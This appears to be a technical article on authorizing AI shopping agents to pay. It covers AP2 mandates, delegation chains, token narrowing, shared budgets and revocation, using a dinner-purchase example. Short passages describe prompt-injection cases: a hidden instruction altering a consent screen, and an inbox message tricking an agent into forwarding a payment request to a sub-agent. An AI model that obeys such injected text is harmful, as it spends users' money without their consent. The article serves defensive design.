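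- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which Dana reads what she is about to permit and approves it.

One company can play several roles if it takes on the duties of each. For instance, A's operator might supply both the agent and the screen, and a large shop might process its own payments. The card network may also check the payment.

Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to run on a language model, and the merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use one too. AP2 bans language models only from the trusted surface, because of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a product description, and the model follows it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own.

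If a model produced the consent screen, a hidden instruction could make it display "ten bottles" while the document Dana was approving allowed thirty. Ordinary code always displays what the document contains. The signing key needs similar protection, because an agent with access to it could approve its own requests. AP2 also requires ordinary code for every validity check, even if a role uses a model for other tasks. A shop may let a chatbot negotiate the price of the wine, but ordinary code must check whether A's mandate is valid.

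The screen does not correct A's misunderstandings. A drafts the mandate from its conversation with Dana, and AP2 does not specify how A should work out what she wants. When she intends to be away, A has to repeat back what it thinks she asked for, and she has to confirm it. So the mandate records what Dana approved, which matches what she wanted only if she read it properly.

### Open and closed mandates

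AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The *checkout mandate* covers what A may buy, and the shop checks it. The *payment mandate* covers how much A may pay, to whom, and from which card or account, and the credential provider and the processor check it.

Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. A *closed* mandate approves one finalized purchase. An *open* mandate sets limits for a purchase whose details aren't settled yet, and it is bound to the key of the agent that may use it.

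If Dana is available when the cart is ready, she needs only closed mandates. She sees the bottles, the price and the shop, and she approves them. This is so close to normal online shopping that, as AP2 acknowledges, a traditional checkout can often replace it. The open mandates are for the case in which she wants A to buy the wine on Friday while she is at work:

1. On Thursday evening A drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both include A's public key.
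2. The trusted surface shows Dana the limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates and hands them to A.
3. On Friday A fills a cart at the shop. The shop signs a record of the cart, with the items and the total, and sends it to A.
4. A writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that cart and signs them with its own key.
5. A sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment token.
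6. A sends the token and the two checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks the payment mandates and charges the card.

Hashes prevent anyone from mixing documents from different purchases. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the cart that the shop signed, so an approval to pay for one cart cannot be used for another. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on. The open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, which stops A from pairing Dana's payment authorization for wine with a different shopping list.

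The shop and the processor each answer with a signed *receipt*, which contains the hash of the closed mandate and indicates either success or an error. A credential provider that refuses a mandate also sends a receipt. The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what each party saw.

A also has to hide whatever a verifier doesn't need. If Dana allowed three wine shops, the one that gets the order should see its own name and only hashes in place of the other two. AP2 requires random data in each hash so that nobody can find the hidden names by hashing a list of likely shops. Because the mandate is split in two, the shop also doesn't need to see the $150 ceiling, and a seller who knew the ceiling could raise its price to match. That protection largely disappears if the shop is its own payment processor, since the processor checks the payment mandate.

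### A mandate for ten bottles

Dana's open mandates for the wine might contain these limits:

| Limit | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed shop | The wine shop | The shop |
| Acceptable items | Three red wines, by product number | The shop |
| Quantity | 10 | The shop |
| Allowed payee | The wine shop | Credential provider, processor |
| Maximum amount | 15000 US cents | Credential provider, processor |
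| Agent's key | A's public key | All three |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | All three |

The maximum is in cents because AP2 defines amounts as whole numbers of a currency's smallest unit. The AP2 documentation is inconsistent about this. Its example of an amount limit contains decimals, and its separate limit on total spending accepts any number without specifying a unit. A developer who set that total limit to 15000, meaning $150, could authorize $15,000 if the credential provider read the figure as dollars. The specification recommends that a mandate expire after the shortest period in which the agent can finish the job, and the mandates in its examples last an hour.

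Suppose A finds one of the three reds at $15 and puts ten bottles in the cart. The shop signs a cart for 15000 cents. The credential provider confirms that the open payment mandate carries a signature it trusts, that A signed the closed one, that the payee is on the list, and that the total does not exceed the limit of 15000 cents. It then releases the token. The shop confirms that the hash matches its latest version of the cart, that it is an allowed shop, and that the cart holds ten acceptable bottles and nothing else. It then takes the payment. If the shop had added 8% sales tax, the total would have been 16200 cents and the credential provider would have refused to release the token. A would then have needed a cheaper wine or a new approval from Dana.

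The item check requires the quantity in the cart to equal the quantity in the mandate, so nine bottles would fail, and so would ten bottles plus a corkscrew. The correct result is less clear if the shop has six bottles of one acceptable red and four of another. AP2's counting method would accept the mixture, but its description of the field requires exactly one of the acceptable items to be present.

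Suppose A puts 30 bottles in the cart, as in the overcharge. The shop signs a cart for 45000 cents, which commits nobody to pay. If A's software then signs the closed mandates, the credential provider finds that 45000 exceeds 15000 and returns an error. It releases no token, so the shop has nothing to charge.

Dana might instead have set the payment limit at $600 to cover the whole dinner. The credential provider would then have approved the 30 bottles, because it checks the payment amount, not the quantity. Only the shop's quantity check would have stopped the order. A shop has some reason to be lax, since it profits from the larger sale. But it would have to sign a receipt that refers to a mandate for ten bottles, which would undermine any later claim of apparent authority.

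### Counting purchases

The spending limit in an open mandate applies to each purchase separately. If A used the same mandate for a second cart of ten bottles, the amount would again be within 15000 cents. AP2 forbids this reuse unless the agent has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and the part of the agent that enforces the rule should be ordinary code. But this leaves enforcement to the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

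For repeated purchases, AP2 has a *budget* limit, which the verifier applies by adding each new amount to what the agent has already spent. This would work for Dana's $600 if one credential provider sees every payment. If A paid for the wine from her wallet and for the food from a card stored elsewhere, neither provider would have the full total. A signed document can't solve this because it doesn't change as the money is spent.

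In a draft framework on September 1, EMVCo (2026) proposed "Intent Services," a shared record where the parties to a payment would register what a consumer authorized, look it up, and update it during and after purchases. EMVCo says cumulative budgets and recurring purchases in particular need such a record. It also suggests that the work may lead to changes in 3-D Secure and a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment. The proposal makes sense, but whoever runs the record would see much of what people buy. EMVCo was still collecting comments at the end of September.

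### Limits that the shop doesn't recognize

The mandate for ten bottles still allows collection on the wrong Saturday. AP2 can restrict the payment date, but version 0.2 defines no limit on when the customer collects the goods.

Developers can add limits, but each needs a unique name, a fixed format and an exact method of evaluation. For example, a developer could define a "collect by" date that the shop's software compares with the slot in the cart. Under AP2, any limit the verifier doesn't recognize counts as a failed check. If the shop's software doesn't support the new limit, the shop returns an error indicating that it could not resolve it, and A can then ask Dana to approve the finished cart herself.

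This is the right default. If shops skipped the limits they didn't recognize, Dana would believe she had fixed the collection date when she hadn't, and she wouldn't find out until Saturday. However, each unusual limit reduces the number of shops where A can buy without her. Developers who want their agents to finish orders will be tempted to leave such limits out, and the mandate will then contain mostly shops, product numbers and prices. A shop that is unsure whether it can supply what Dana wants may also insist that she come back and confirm.

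### Who vouches for Dana's approval

All of this depends on the signature on the open mandates, and someone the shop trusts has to vouch that the signature reflects Dana's consent. AP2 offers two ways to do this.

In the first, an outside issuer such as Dana's bank gives her a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface uses it to sign the mandate. The shop trusts the issuer to ensure that the surface signs only after she has agreed. One credential works with many agents, so the shop needs no relationship with A's operator. AP2's worked example uses a digital payment credential for cards. EMVCo put this type of credential out for initial public review until July 23, 2026, so the necessary pieces were still being developed then.

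In the second, A's operator vouches for Dana. She approves the limits on a screen the operator controls, and the operator signs with its own key. This is simpler because nobody has to issue her anything. But each shop must decide which operators to trust, and a small wine shop will probably accept a few well-known ones and refuse the rest. The operator must also keep the key where its own agent can't use it.

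The second model also has a legal weakness, because apparent authority has to rest on something Dana communicated. A mandate signed with Dana's credential is good evidence of a statement by Dana, but one signed by A's operator is a statement by her legal agent that she agreed. If she did agree, the operator had actual authority and the difference doesn't matter. If she denies it, the shop's main evidence that she approved the order comes from the company whose software placed it. Shops selling expensive goods would be sensible to ask for the outside issuer. AP2 also permits an operator to act as the issuer, but an operator in that role would be no more independent.

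### One shopping agent at a time

Everything so far has assumed that A buys the wine, but in the original plan C buys it, two links further down. Delegation from one shopping agent to another is outside the scope of version 0.2, although the specification notes that the protocol could in principle support it. A partial workaround is for A to choose C before Dana approves anything. The open mandates could then contain C's key instead of A's, and the shop could check C's order as if C were Dana's only agent. But B would usually pick C later, while Dana was away, and Dana would have to come back and sign again.

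Version 0.2 is still the latest in AP2's documentation, and further standardization now falls to two working groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on April 28 that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The alliance says that members from Amazon, Google and Okta co-chair its group on authenticating agents, and that members from Visa and Mastercard chair its group on payments. A common format is more likely because the companies that would have to accept each other's mandates are writing the rules together. In September, however, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would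 confirm it.

### What the card networks and OpenAI offer

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, has a similar purpose to AP2 and is compatible with it. The Paypers describes it as a tamper-resistant record linking a consumer's identity, what she authorized and what the agent did, which she, the merchant and the card issuer can all consult. The record would help the issuer in the overcharge case. It covers a consumer delegating a task to an AI agent, as Dana does with A in the dinner example. The delegations from A to B and from B to C would need separate rules.

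Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, has a narrower aim than AP2. It deals mainly with authentication, while AP2 deals mainly with authorization. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop looks up the agent's public key to distinguish it from an unknown bot. The request can also carry details about the customer and the payment. If C, a sub-agent, were enrolled, it could sign its own requests, and the shop would learn its identity. But the signature would not show that Dana had let A hire B, or that B had set a ceiling of $150.

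Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa's agreement with OpenAI would let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide when an agent must ask for approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. If only Visa and OpenAI hold the users' limits, a shop has to rely on them to apply those limits, whereas a shop that receives an AP2 checkout mandate can run the check itself.

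ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, does not currently use limits set in advance. Dana would add her card once. Before each purchase, she would review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a check such as a fingerprint, which creates a record of what she allowed. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the agent sees her real card details.

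The token looks like a card, so a shop can accept it with its existing systems and doesn't need software for reading mandates, which is a big practical advantage over AP2. But the shop can't check the order against anything Dana signed. It also can't always tell a legitimate agent from a fraudster, and OpenAI warns that merchants' risk systems may decline or cancel good orders.

A sub-agent has no formal role in this process, but it may not need one. C could choose the wine and pass the choice to A, which could then show Dana the finished order and pay with the token once she approved it. Her approval would cover the order regardless of which agent assembled it. C would only advise and never handle the payment, so doubts about B's power to appoint it would matter much less.

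The wallet is the first integration of American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences programme, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). In that integration, too, the cardholder approves a completed purchase.

### Asking every time or setting limits in advance

OpenAI presents the check on every purchase as a safeguard, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases to agents within limits on spending, category or time. Visa also expects most agents to ask for approval at first, while people learn to trust them, according to Fortune (2026).

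An agent that needs approval for every purchase still does the tasks that take most of the time, such as comparing wines, finding a shop with ten bottles in stock and filling in the forms. Wagman argues that the safeguard should go because such an agent is just "a faster checkout button", but that description leaves out this work. Approving a purchase with a thumbprint takes a second. For a dinner with one order each for wine, food and tables, Dana would have to do so three times, and each time she would have a chance to notice mistakes that no limit covers. If the screen showed the full date of the collection slot, she might well spot the wrong Saturday.

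The user might also approve a payment without reading the details, since people who confirm many small things tend to stop reading them. Approvals also fail when the user can't answer in time. AP2's documentation gives the examples of buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. And users won't approve each payment of a few cents that agents make for data or computing power, because a person's time is worth more than the purchase.

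Advance limits have the opposite strengths. They work at any hour, and as well on the thousandth purchase as on the first. With a working limit of $150 on total spending, Dana can't lose more than $150 on wine, whatever A has misunderstood. Below that cap, advance limits stop only the mistakes that somebody anticipated.

The two can work together, and for most household purchases they probably should. Wagman suggests mandates that say when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." AP2 already supports this, because an order can go back to the user when the shop can't resolve a check. It lacks a standard limit for refundability, but the sample cart in its documentation includes the shop's returns policy, which software could compare with such a limit. Dana could have let A buy anything refundable under $150 and required it to ask about the rest. The order for the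 nonrefundable wine would then have come to her for approval, with the date on it.

When C does the buying, that question has to go from the shop to Dana through B and A, and either of them could reword it. So she needs to see on her screen the cart that the shop signed.

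## Passing narrower authority down the chain and taking it back

AP2's mandates cover only one shopping agent, but here A passes authority to B, and B passes it to C, which buys the wine. Each agent should pass on less authority than it holds, and the shop or card issuer should be able to check that it did. Dana should be able to cancel all of this authority on Friday.

### Handing over the same credential

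If A and B passed on A's $600 bearer token unchanged, C could buy 30 bottles for $450, hire its own agents, or spend the whole budget before D and E bought anything. Dana also couldn't stop C without stopping A, because cancelling the token cancels every copy.

Delegating to C can go wrong even if C is honest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes an agent asked to summarize the invoices in a user's inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the sub-agent pays because it has a valid credential. Security engineers call a program like this a *confused deputy*, because it has real authority and someone else tricks it into using it. If C had permission to buy only $150 of wine,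 the same trick could waste at most $150.

### Exchanging one token for another

The established alternative is IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. It relies on an *authorization server*, a service that issues tokens and that the party receiving them trusts. In the dinner example it could work like this:

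1. A holds a token about Dana with a limit of $600.
2. A's software sends the server that token and a second one that identifies B.
3. The server applies its own policy and issues a new token. This one is still about Dana, but it identifies B as the current actor and has a limit of $400.
4. B does the same for C, whose token has a limit of $150.

C never receives A's token. If a request includes only the token about Dana, the new holder *impersonates* her, and the shop cannot tell that anyone else is involved. Including both tokens lets the server record that somebody is acting for her.

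The record goes in a field called "act", which identifies the current actor and can contain another "act" field for the previous actor. C's token could therefore list C, with B nested inside C's entry and A inside B's. The standard requires whoever receives the token to base the access decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so verifiers may not use them as proof of the chain. Their entries also contain no limits or expiry dates, only identities, so the shop couldn't compare C's $150 with B's $400 even if the standard allowed it.

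That is reasonable if everyone trusts the server to decide correctly, but it makes the narrowing depend on the server's policy. The standard suggests restricting what a token allows and how long it lasts, yet Surapani and colleagues found nothing in the OAuth family that guarantees each new token is narrower than the last. All three operators would also have to accept the same server, or servers that trust each other, and be able to reach one whenever an agent hired another.

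Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "files.read". A later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can hold structured details such as an amount, but the companies still have to agree on what the details mean. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it. They propose that a central system evaluate the chain of permissions at every request, so that it can apply conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware".

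*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the history across successive token exchanges to make it more trustworthy, with options to disclose all or part of the chain. The June text is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

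A holder can also narrow a token without asking a server. *Macaroons*, which researchers introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds one add a restriction, called a caveat, that later holders can't remove. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a check value for the token. Each new caveat produces a new check value from the old one:

- s₀ = H(K, "Dana's dinner, at most $600")
- s₁ = H(s₀, "at most $400")
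- s₂ = H(s₁, "wine only, at most $150")

H is a keyed hash, which combines a secret with data to produce a fingerprint. A gives B the text and s₁, and B gives C the longer text and s₂. C would need s₁ to remove the last caveat, but it can't feasibly compute s₁ from s₂. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the sequence. It accepts a purchase only if every caveat holds, so a later caveat of "at most $500" would not raise B's limit of $400.

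Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, so the wine shop would have to ask the issuer. *Biscuit*, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token offline. It expresses restrictions in a small logic language, and each block a holder adds can only narrow the permission.

Another approach gives each link its own signed document. AP2 already does this once, when A signs a closed mandate that refers to Dana's open one. To extend the chain, A would sign a mandate containing B's public key and the hash of Dana's mandate, and B would sign one for C in the same way. The shop would receive all the documents and check them in order, starting with Dana's signature.

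*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) sets out rules for such a chain. Each mandate must include its parent's hash, name the same human principal, and be signed by the agent that the parent authorized. It can't expire later than its parent or allow an action that the parent doesn't. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid.

PAP's test for allowed actions is too crude to enforce Dana's budget. It compares only the type of action and the type of object, and if the parent specifies an object type, the child must specify the same one. So if B may buy "products", it can't use that field to restrict C to "wine". A price ceiling would naturally go among a mandate's extra conditions, but the test doesn't check those. B could have a $400 limit, sign a mandate giving C a $500 limit, and still pass the test, so a payment company would have to compare the amounts itself.

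Two other proposals for AI agents focus on proving a person's involvement. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, with a signed credential that links a user, a specific agent and the agent's permissions. In its example of a flight purchase, the user authorizes the agent at booking services that store her card and can enforce a spending limit, instead of pasting card details into a prompt. The paper also proposes translating plain-language permissions into rules that software can check, which would help with a request as loose as Dana's.

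*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which puts the whole delegation history into a single token. The token starts with a signed record of what the human authorized, and each agent that delegates adds an entry. The signature on each entry covers everything before it, so deleting B's entry would make the checks on later signatures fail. HDP fixes the permission when the issuer creates the token, so B's $150 ceiling for C could appear only in a description, and the protocol leaves enforcement to the application. In version 0.1, the issuer's key makes every signature, so an entry attributed to B doesn't prove that B wrote it.

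Of these designs, OAuth and macaroons are in operational use, according to Surapani and colleagues. They found evidence of OAuth working across companies on the ordinary web, but for agents they found evidence of it working only within single organizations. HDP and PAP are Internet-Drafts, and HDP also has a code library. South and colleagues' credential is a proposed framework. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain with several links. Even basic signing was rare in 2025. Dalugoda cites an index in which one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

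### What narrowing guarantees

The rule behind all this is simple to write down. Let P₁ be the set of purchases Dana allows A to make, P₂ the set A allows B, and P₃ the set B allows C. Narrowing requires

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For a chain of any length, each Pₖ₊₁ must be a subset of Pₖ.

An order for ten bottles for $150 belongs to all three sets. The $450 overcharge belongs to P₁, because it is below $600, but not to P₂ or P₃. A verifier that checks the whole chain would reject the overcharge even if C's own mandate allowed it.

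The wrong Saturday is harder to catch if Dana's mandate contains no date, because B can add one, and a mandate that requires collection a week late is still a valid subset of hers. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a language model may choose the permissions, while cryptography only prevents later holders from expanding them. If Dana's mandate contains the right date, no purchase can satisfy both that date and B's wrong one, so C has to come back and ask.

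The companies also need a common vocabulary. If A allows B to spend on "catering" and B allows C to spend on "beverages", the shop's software can't determine whether beverages count as catering unless somebody has defined both terms.

### Three permissions that add up to too much

If B may spend $400 and gives C, D and E permission to spend $150 each, each chain passes the check because each permission is narrower than B's own. Together, however, C, D and E may spend $450.

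The subset rule checks each purchase separately, but B's $400 limit is supposed to cover several purchases combined. The shop that receives C's chain has no reason to know that D and E exist. PAP's delegation rules have the same gap, because they compare each child with its parent but never add up the children's limits. If A and B can still spend their own full limits after delegating, the five agents could spend $600 + $400 + $450 = $1,450 of Dana's money without any agent exceeding its individual limit.

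One solution is to *reserve* the money when granting the permission. If B starts with $400 and sets aside $150 each for C and D, it has $100 left. It can't then give E $150, so it has to offer E the remaining $100, reduce another agent's share or ask A for more. The amount spent plus the amounts still reserved can never exceed $400.

The drawback is that money can sit unused. Suppose the wine costs $90, the food $150 and the tables $120. The $360 total is within budget, but E can't pay for the tables with $100 while C holds $60 it doesn't need. B can release that $60 only when C has finished or its permission has expired, which may be too late. In return, each agent can pay without waiting for a central record of the others' spending, and nobody needs to see all the purchases.

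Reservation also depends on B to keep an honest count of how much it has delegated. If B signs three $150 mandates that together exceed its limit, each shop still sees a valid chain. As with AP2's open mandates, someone also has to stop C from spending its $150 twice.

The other solution is to check every purchase against one *shared running total*. C could spend $90, D $150 and E $120, leaving $40 for ice. No money sits idle, but every payment has to wait for approval from whoever keeps the total, and if that service is down, nobody can buy anything. The keeper also learns when and how much the agents spend, and probably where. This hardly matters for one dinner, but a year of these records would reveal a lot about a household.

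A shared total is also first come, first served. If C and D each spend $150, E has only $100 left and can't hire tables for $120. Dana then has wine and food but no tables. With budget reservations, B would have discovered the shortage before anyone bought anything.

A running total can fail to enforce a spending limit when two purchases are requested at the same time. Suppose C has spent $150, leaving $250, and D and E each ask to spend $150. If the system reads the balance for both requests before it deducts either amount, it approves both, and the total is $450 again. Making the check and the deduction one indivisible, or *atomic*, step prevents this. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks budgets. Its guarantee likewise assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

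In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) combine the two cures in a design for their company, ChainIT. Just before payment, the system atomically reserves the exact amount of the transaction, then issues a short-lived credential that works once, for that transaction only. In the dinner example, the $120 for the tables would be unavailable to the others for a few seconds instead of all Friday. The system still has to keep the money reserved if the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through.

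The company that holds Dana's card is the obvious choice to keep the total. It already sees every card payment, so she would lose little additional privacy. If her agents paid from several accounts, the providers would need a shared record like the one EMVCo has proposed. Sellers of some medicines need shared purchase totals for much the same reason.

### Limiting the number of links

Dana might also want to limit how far agents can pass on her authority. A limit of two links would allow A to hire B but prevent B from passing on authority to C. HDP has an optional field for this limit, which the verifier compares with the number of entries in the token. But this check counts only the delegations that agents record. B could still ask C to recommend a wine and then place the order itself, which is arguably fine because the authority to spend would stay with B.

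UPI Circle, part of India's instant payment system, uses a single level of delegation. An account holder can authorize up to five secondary users, according to *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), an announcement from NPCI, which runs the system. Each secondary user can accept delegation from only one account holder. Under full delegation, a secondary user can pay up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month without the account holder's approval. Under partial delegation, the account holder approves every payment with a PIN.

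A summary reprinted with NPCI's *Introduction of "UPI Circle"* (2024) puts the monthly cap at ₹25,000, but Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* reports a cap of ₹15,000 in BHIM. An NPCI subsidiary runs the BHIM payment app, so the lower figure is probably in use. BHIM lets a delegation last up to five years.

According to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), the scheme has also been open to software and connected devices since October 8, 2025, so an assistant like A could be a secondary user. NPCI's announcement provides for the account holder to delegate, but not for a secondary user to do so, so A would have to make any payment that B or C proposed.

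This design avoids much of the arithmetic above. With five secondary users at ₹15,000 each, the account holder's exposure is at most ₹75,000 a month, however many other agents help choose the purchases. The one-account-holder rule also prevents two customers' authority from getting mixed up in one secondary user. But a commercial wine agent with thousands of customers would need a separate identity for each. An agent that had to wait for A to pay could also miss a sale that ended in seconds. For household shopping, one level is probably enough.

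### Seven requirements and the gaps in current systems

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents. They present the list as open to criticism and extension, and it is useful here because it puts narrowing alongside the other controls a chain needs:

| Requirement | For the wine order | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The shop can trace the order through C, B and A to Dana | Each company verifies only its own part of the chain |
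| Explicit delegation | C's permission specifies the goods, limits, period and purpose | No common way to describe a task to software |
| Narrowing | C receives no more authority than B had | The receiver can't check this when companies use different terms |
| Aggregate bounds | Steps that Dana allowed separately don't add up to something she didn't allow | No system limits the combined result by the original task |
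| Validity in time | C's permission ends when Dana cancels, even if its token hasn't expired | Cancellation doesn't reach agents at other companies |
| Enforcement when the agent acts | Software outside the AI model can block the order | No standard determines where this check takes place |
| Tamper-resistant records | Dana can reconstruct afterwards who did what | Companies can't easily match their logs |

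The review identifies enforcement and aggregate bounds as the main unresolved gaps. Enforcement is more advanced, since several research systems already check an agent's actions before they take effect. None of the ten families of mechanism the review examined was rated higher than "partial" for aggregate bounds.

The review's aggregate bounds apply to information rather than money. An assistant might have permission to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox, and combine them to infer something that none of them reveals alone. The three payments of $150 have the same structure but are much easier to control, because dollars can be added up and nobody has an equivalent way to add up inferences.

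Surapani and colleagues also apply the list to three setups. One uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, with OAuth inside a single company, and another is Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. Both do reasonably well on enforcement and expiry but are rated "none" on narrowing. On Bedrock, for example, an agent calls another under the permissions of its assigned role, not a reduced version of what the user allowed.

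Dana's dinner most resembles the third setup, in which an agent at one company delegates to an agent at another and the two share no identity provider, vocabulary or logs. That setup rates "none" on all seven requirements. The reviewers found no documented implementation and assembled the case from protocol descriptions, so the rating applies to companies that have agreed on nothing in advance. Companies could do better by agreeing on a common mandate format and a shared total.

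### Taking authority back with short expiry

Suppose Dana cancels the dinner at noon on Friday. A stops immediately, but C already has a token whose signature the shop can check without contacting anyone. Unless the shop is told about the cancellation, C can keep buying until the token expires.

With tokens that last 60 minutes, C's could be valid until 1 p.m. if it was issued just before noon. With five-minute tokens, the latest time is 12:05. What this means in money depends on when C was going to buy. Suppose it would have placed its $150 order at some random time between noon and 6 p.m., a period of 360 minutes, and that nobody renews its token after Dana cancels:

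| Token lifetime | Latest possible order | Chance that the order goes through | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1:00 p.m. | 60/360, or 1 in 6 | $25.00 |
| 5 minutes | 12:05 p.m. | 5/360, or 1 in 72 | $2.08 |

Tokens that expire sooner make a loss less likely but don't reduce the maximum loss. C, D and E could all place their orders at 12:01, and Dana would then owe up to $400 if someone enforces B's limit, or up to $450 if nobody does.

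Short expiry helps more when agents make many small payments. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the number of actions an agent could still take:

rate × (token lifetime + time for the cancellation to arrive).

If an agent buys data ten times a minute and the delay is one minute, it could make 10 × (60 + 1) = 610 more payments with hour-long tokens and 10 × (5 + 1) = 60 with five-minute tokens.

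These figures assume that no agent can issue a token that outlasts its own. Suppose B's hour-long token expires at 1 p.m. and B, unaware of the cancellation, renews C's token at 12:59. If C's new token lasts the full hour, C can buy wine until 1:59, almost two hours after Dana cancelled. With five-minute tokens, the same mistake would let C keep buying until about 12:09. PAP's rule that a child can't expire after its parent prevents this.

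Tokens in the IETF standard's examples last an hour, while HDP's last 24 hours by default. An HDP token issued just before Dana cancelled would still be valid at noon on Saturday, and HDP has no registry for cancelling it. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for more security-sensitive uses.

Agents have to renew shorter tokens more often. With five-minute tokens, B, C, D and E need a total of 48 renewals an hour, compared with four for hour-long tokens. If the service that issues the five-minute tokens is down for six minutes, all four agents have to stop.

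### Checking before each purchase

The shop could instead ask the issuer whether C's token is still valid before accepting the order. C would then lose the ability to buy at that shop as soon as the issuer learned of Dana's cancellation. But the issuer would learn where C shops, and a shop that couldn't reach the issuer would have to lose the sale or risk accepting an invalid token.

A stored answer reduces both problems but gives less protection than a live check. If the shop accepts answers up to five minutes old, Dana's exposure is about the same as with a five-minute token. Blackburn and colleagues base the choice on risk, so a stored answer may be enough for a routine payment, while a high-risk one requires a live check. A non-refundable order would be a good candidate for a live check.

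In a chain like hers, Dana could also use the shared running total to cancel the whole dinner. Every purchase must already be checked against it, so she could set the remaining budget to zero, and nobody would have to find C or even know that it existed. This would stop payments but not contracts, so Dana might still have to warn a shop that knows C as her buyer, because of C's lingering authority.

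### Cancelling a link and everything below it

Sometimes Dana will want to remove only part of the chain. If A drops B, C, D and E should also lose their authority, because all of it came through B. But if A's operator only deletes B from its own records, agents at other companies may keep acting on that authority.

Cancelling everything below a link can also be wrong. Suppose D, the food agent, has separately hired C to buy cooking wine. B then decides against table wine and cancels its link to C. C should still be able to buy the cooking wine, because it has a valid chain through D.

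Liu and colleagues turn this into an exact rule. Let G be the map of all links, e the cancelled link and reach(G) the set of agents connected to the user by a valid path. The agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where the backslash means "remove these from the set". If A cancels its link to B, the result is B, C, D and E. If B cancels its direct link to C, nobody loses authority entirely, because C still has a path through D. C should nevertheless lose the $150 for table wine and keep only what D allowed, so a payment system needs to apply the rule to each permission separately. It also has to keep each customer's money apart. Otherwise, another customer's valid link to C could leave it with access to Dana's card.

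Liu and colleagues tested the rule by simulating 1,960 cancellations in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 of them, the agent had another valid link. The exact rule always preserved that link, while cancelling everything below the cancelled link always removed it. Cancelling only within one company's systems missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect should have crossed a company boundary. The researchers designed the workflows, so the counts don't show how often these situations occur in practice. In Dana's chain, however, every link between agents crosses a company boundary, and an agent that keeps spending is a bigger problem for her than one that stops too soon.

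If B and D cancel their links to C at the same time, C should lose all its authority. But a system that checks each link separately leaves C's authority in place, because the other link still counts as valid during each check. In a test on nearly 40,000 sets of cancelled links in random networks, this shortcut failed to cut off at least one agent about 21% of the time.

To apply the rule, a system has to record who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organization withdraws the grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if the agent has an independent grant from someone else. A record showing only that the agent "may export data" isn't enough to decide this, because before the withdrawal it is the same whether or not the agent has an independent grant.

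Orders already on their way are a separate problem. C may have sent a payment request at 11:59 that reaches the bank at 12:01. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes tracking requests sent under the old authority as well as who may send new ones. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also repeat an action when it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked, so C could order the wine twice if the shop's confirmation never arrived. When Dana cancels, her agents should list every pending order and look for a confirmation before retrying any. If the shop has already accepted the order, revocation can't undo it, and Dana has to ask for a refund.

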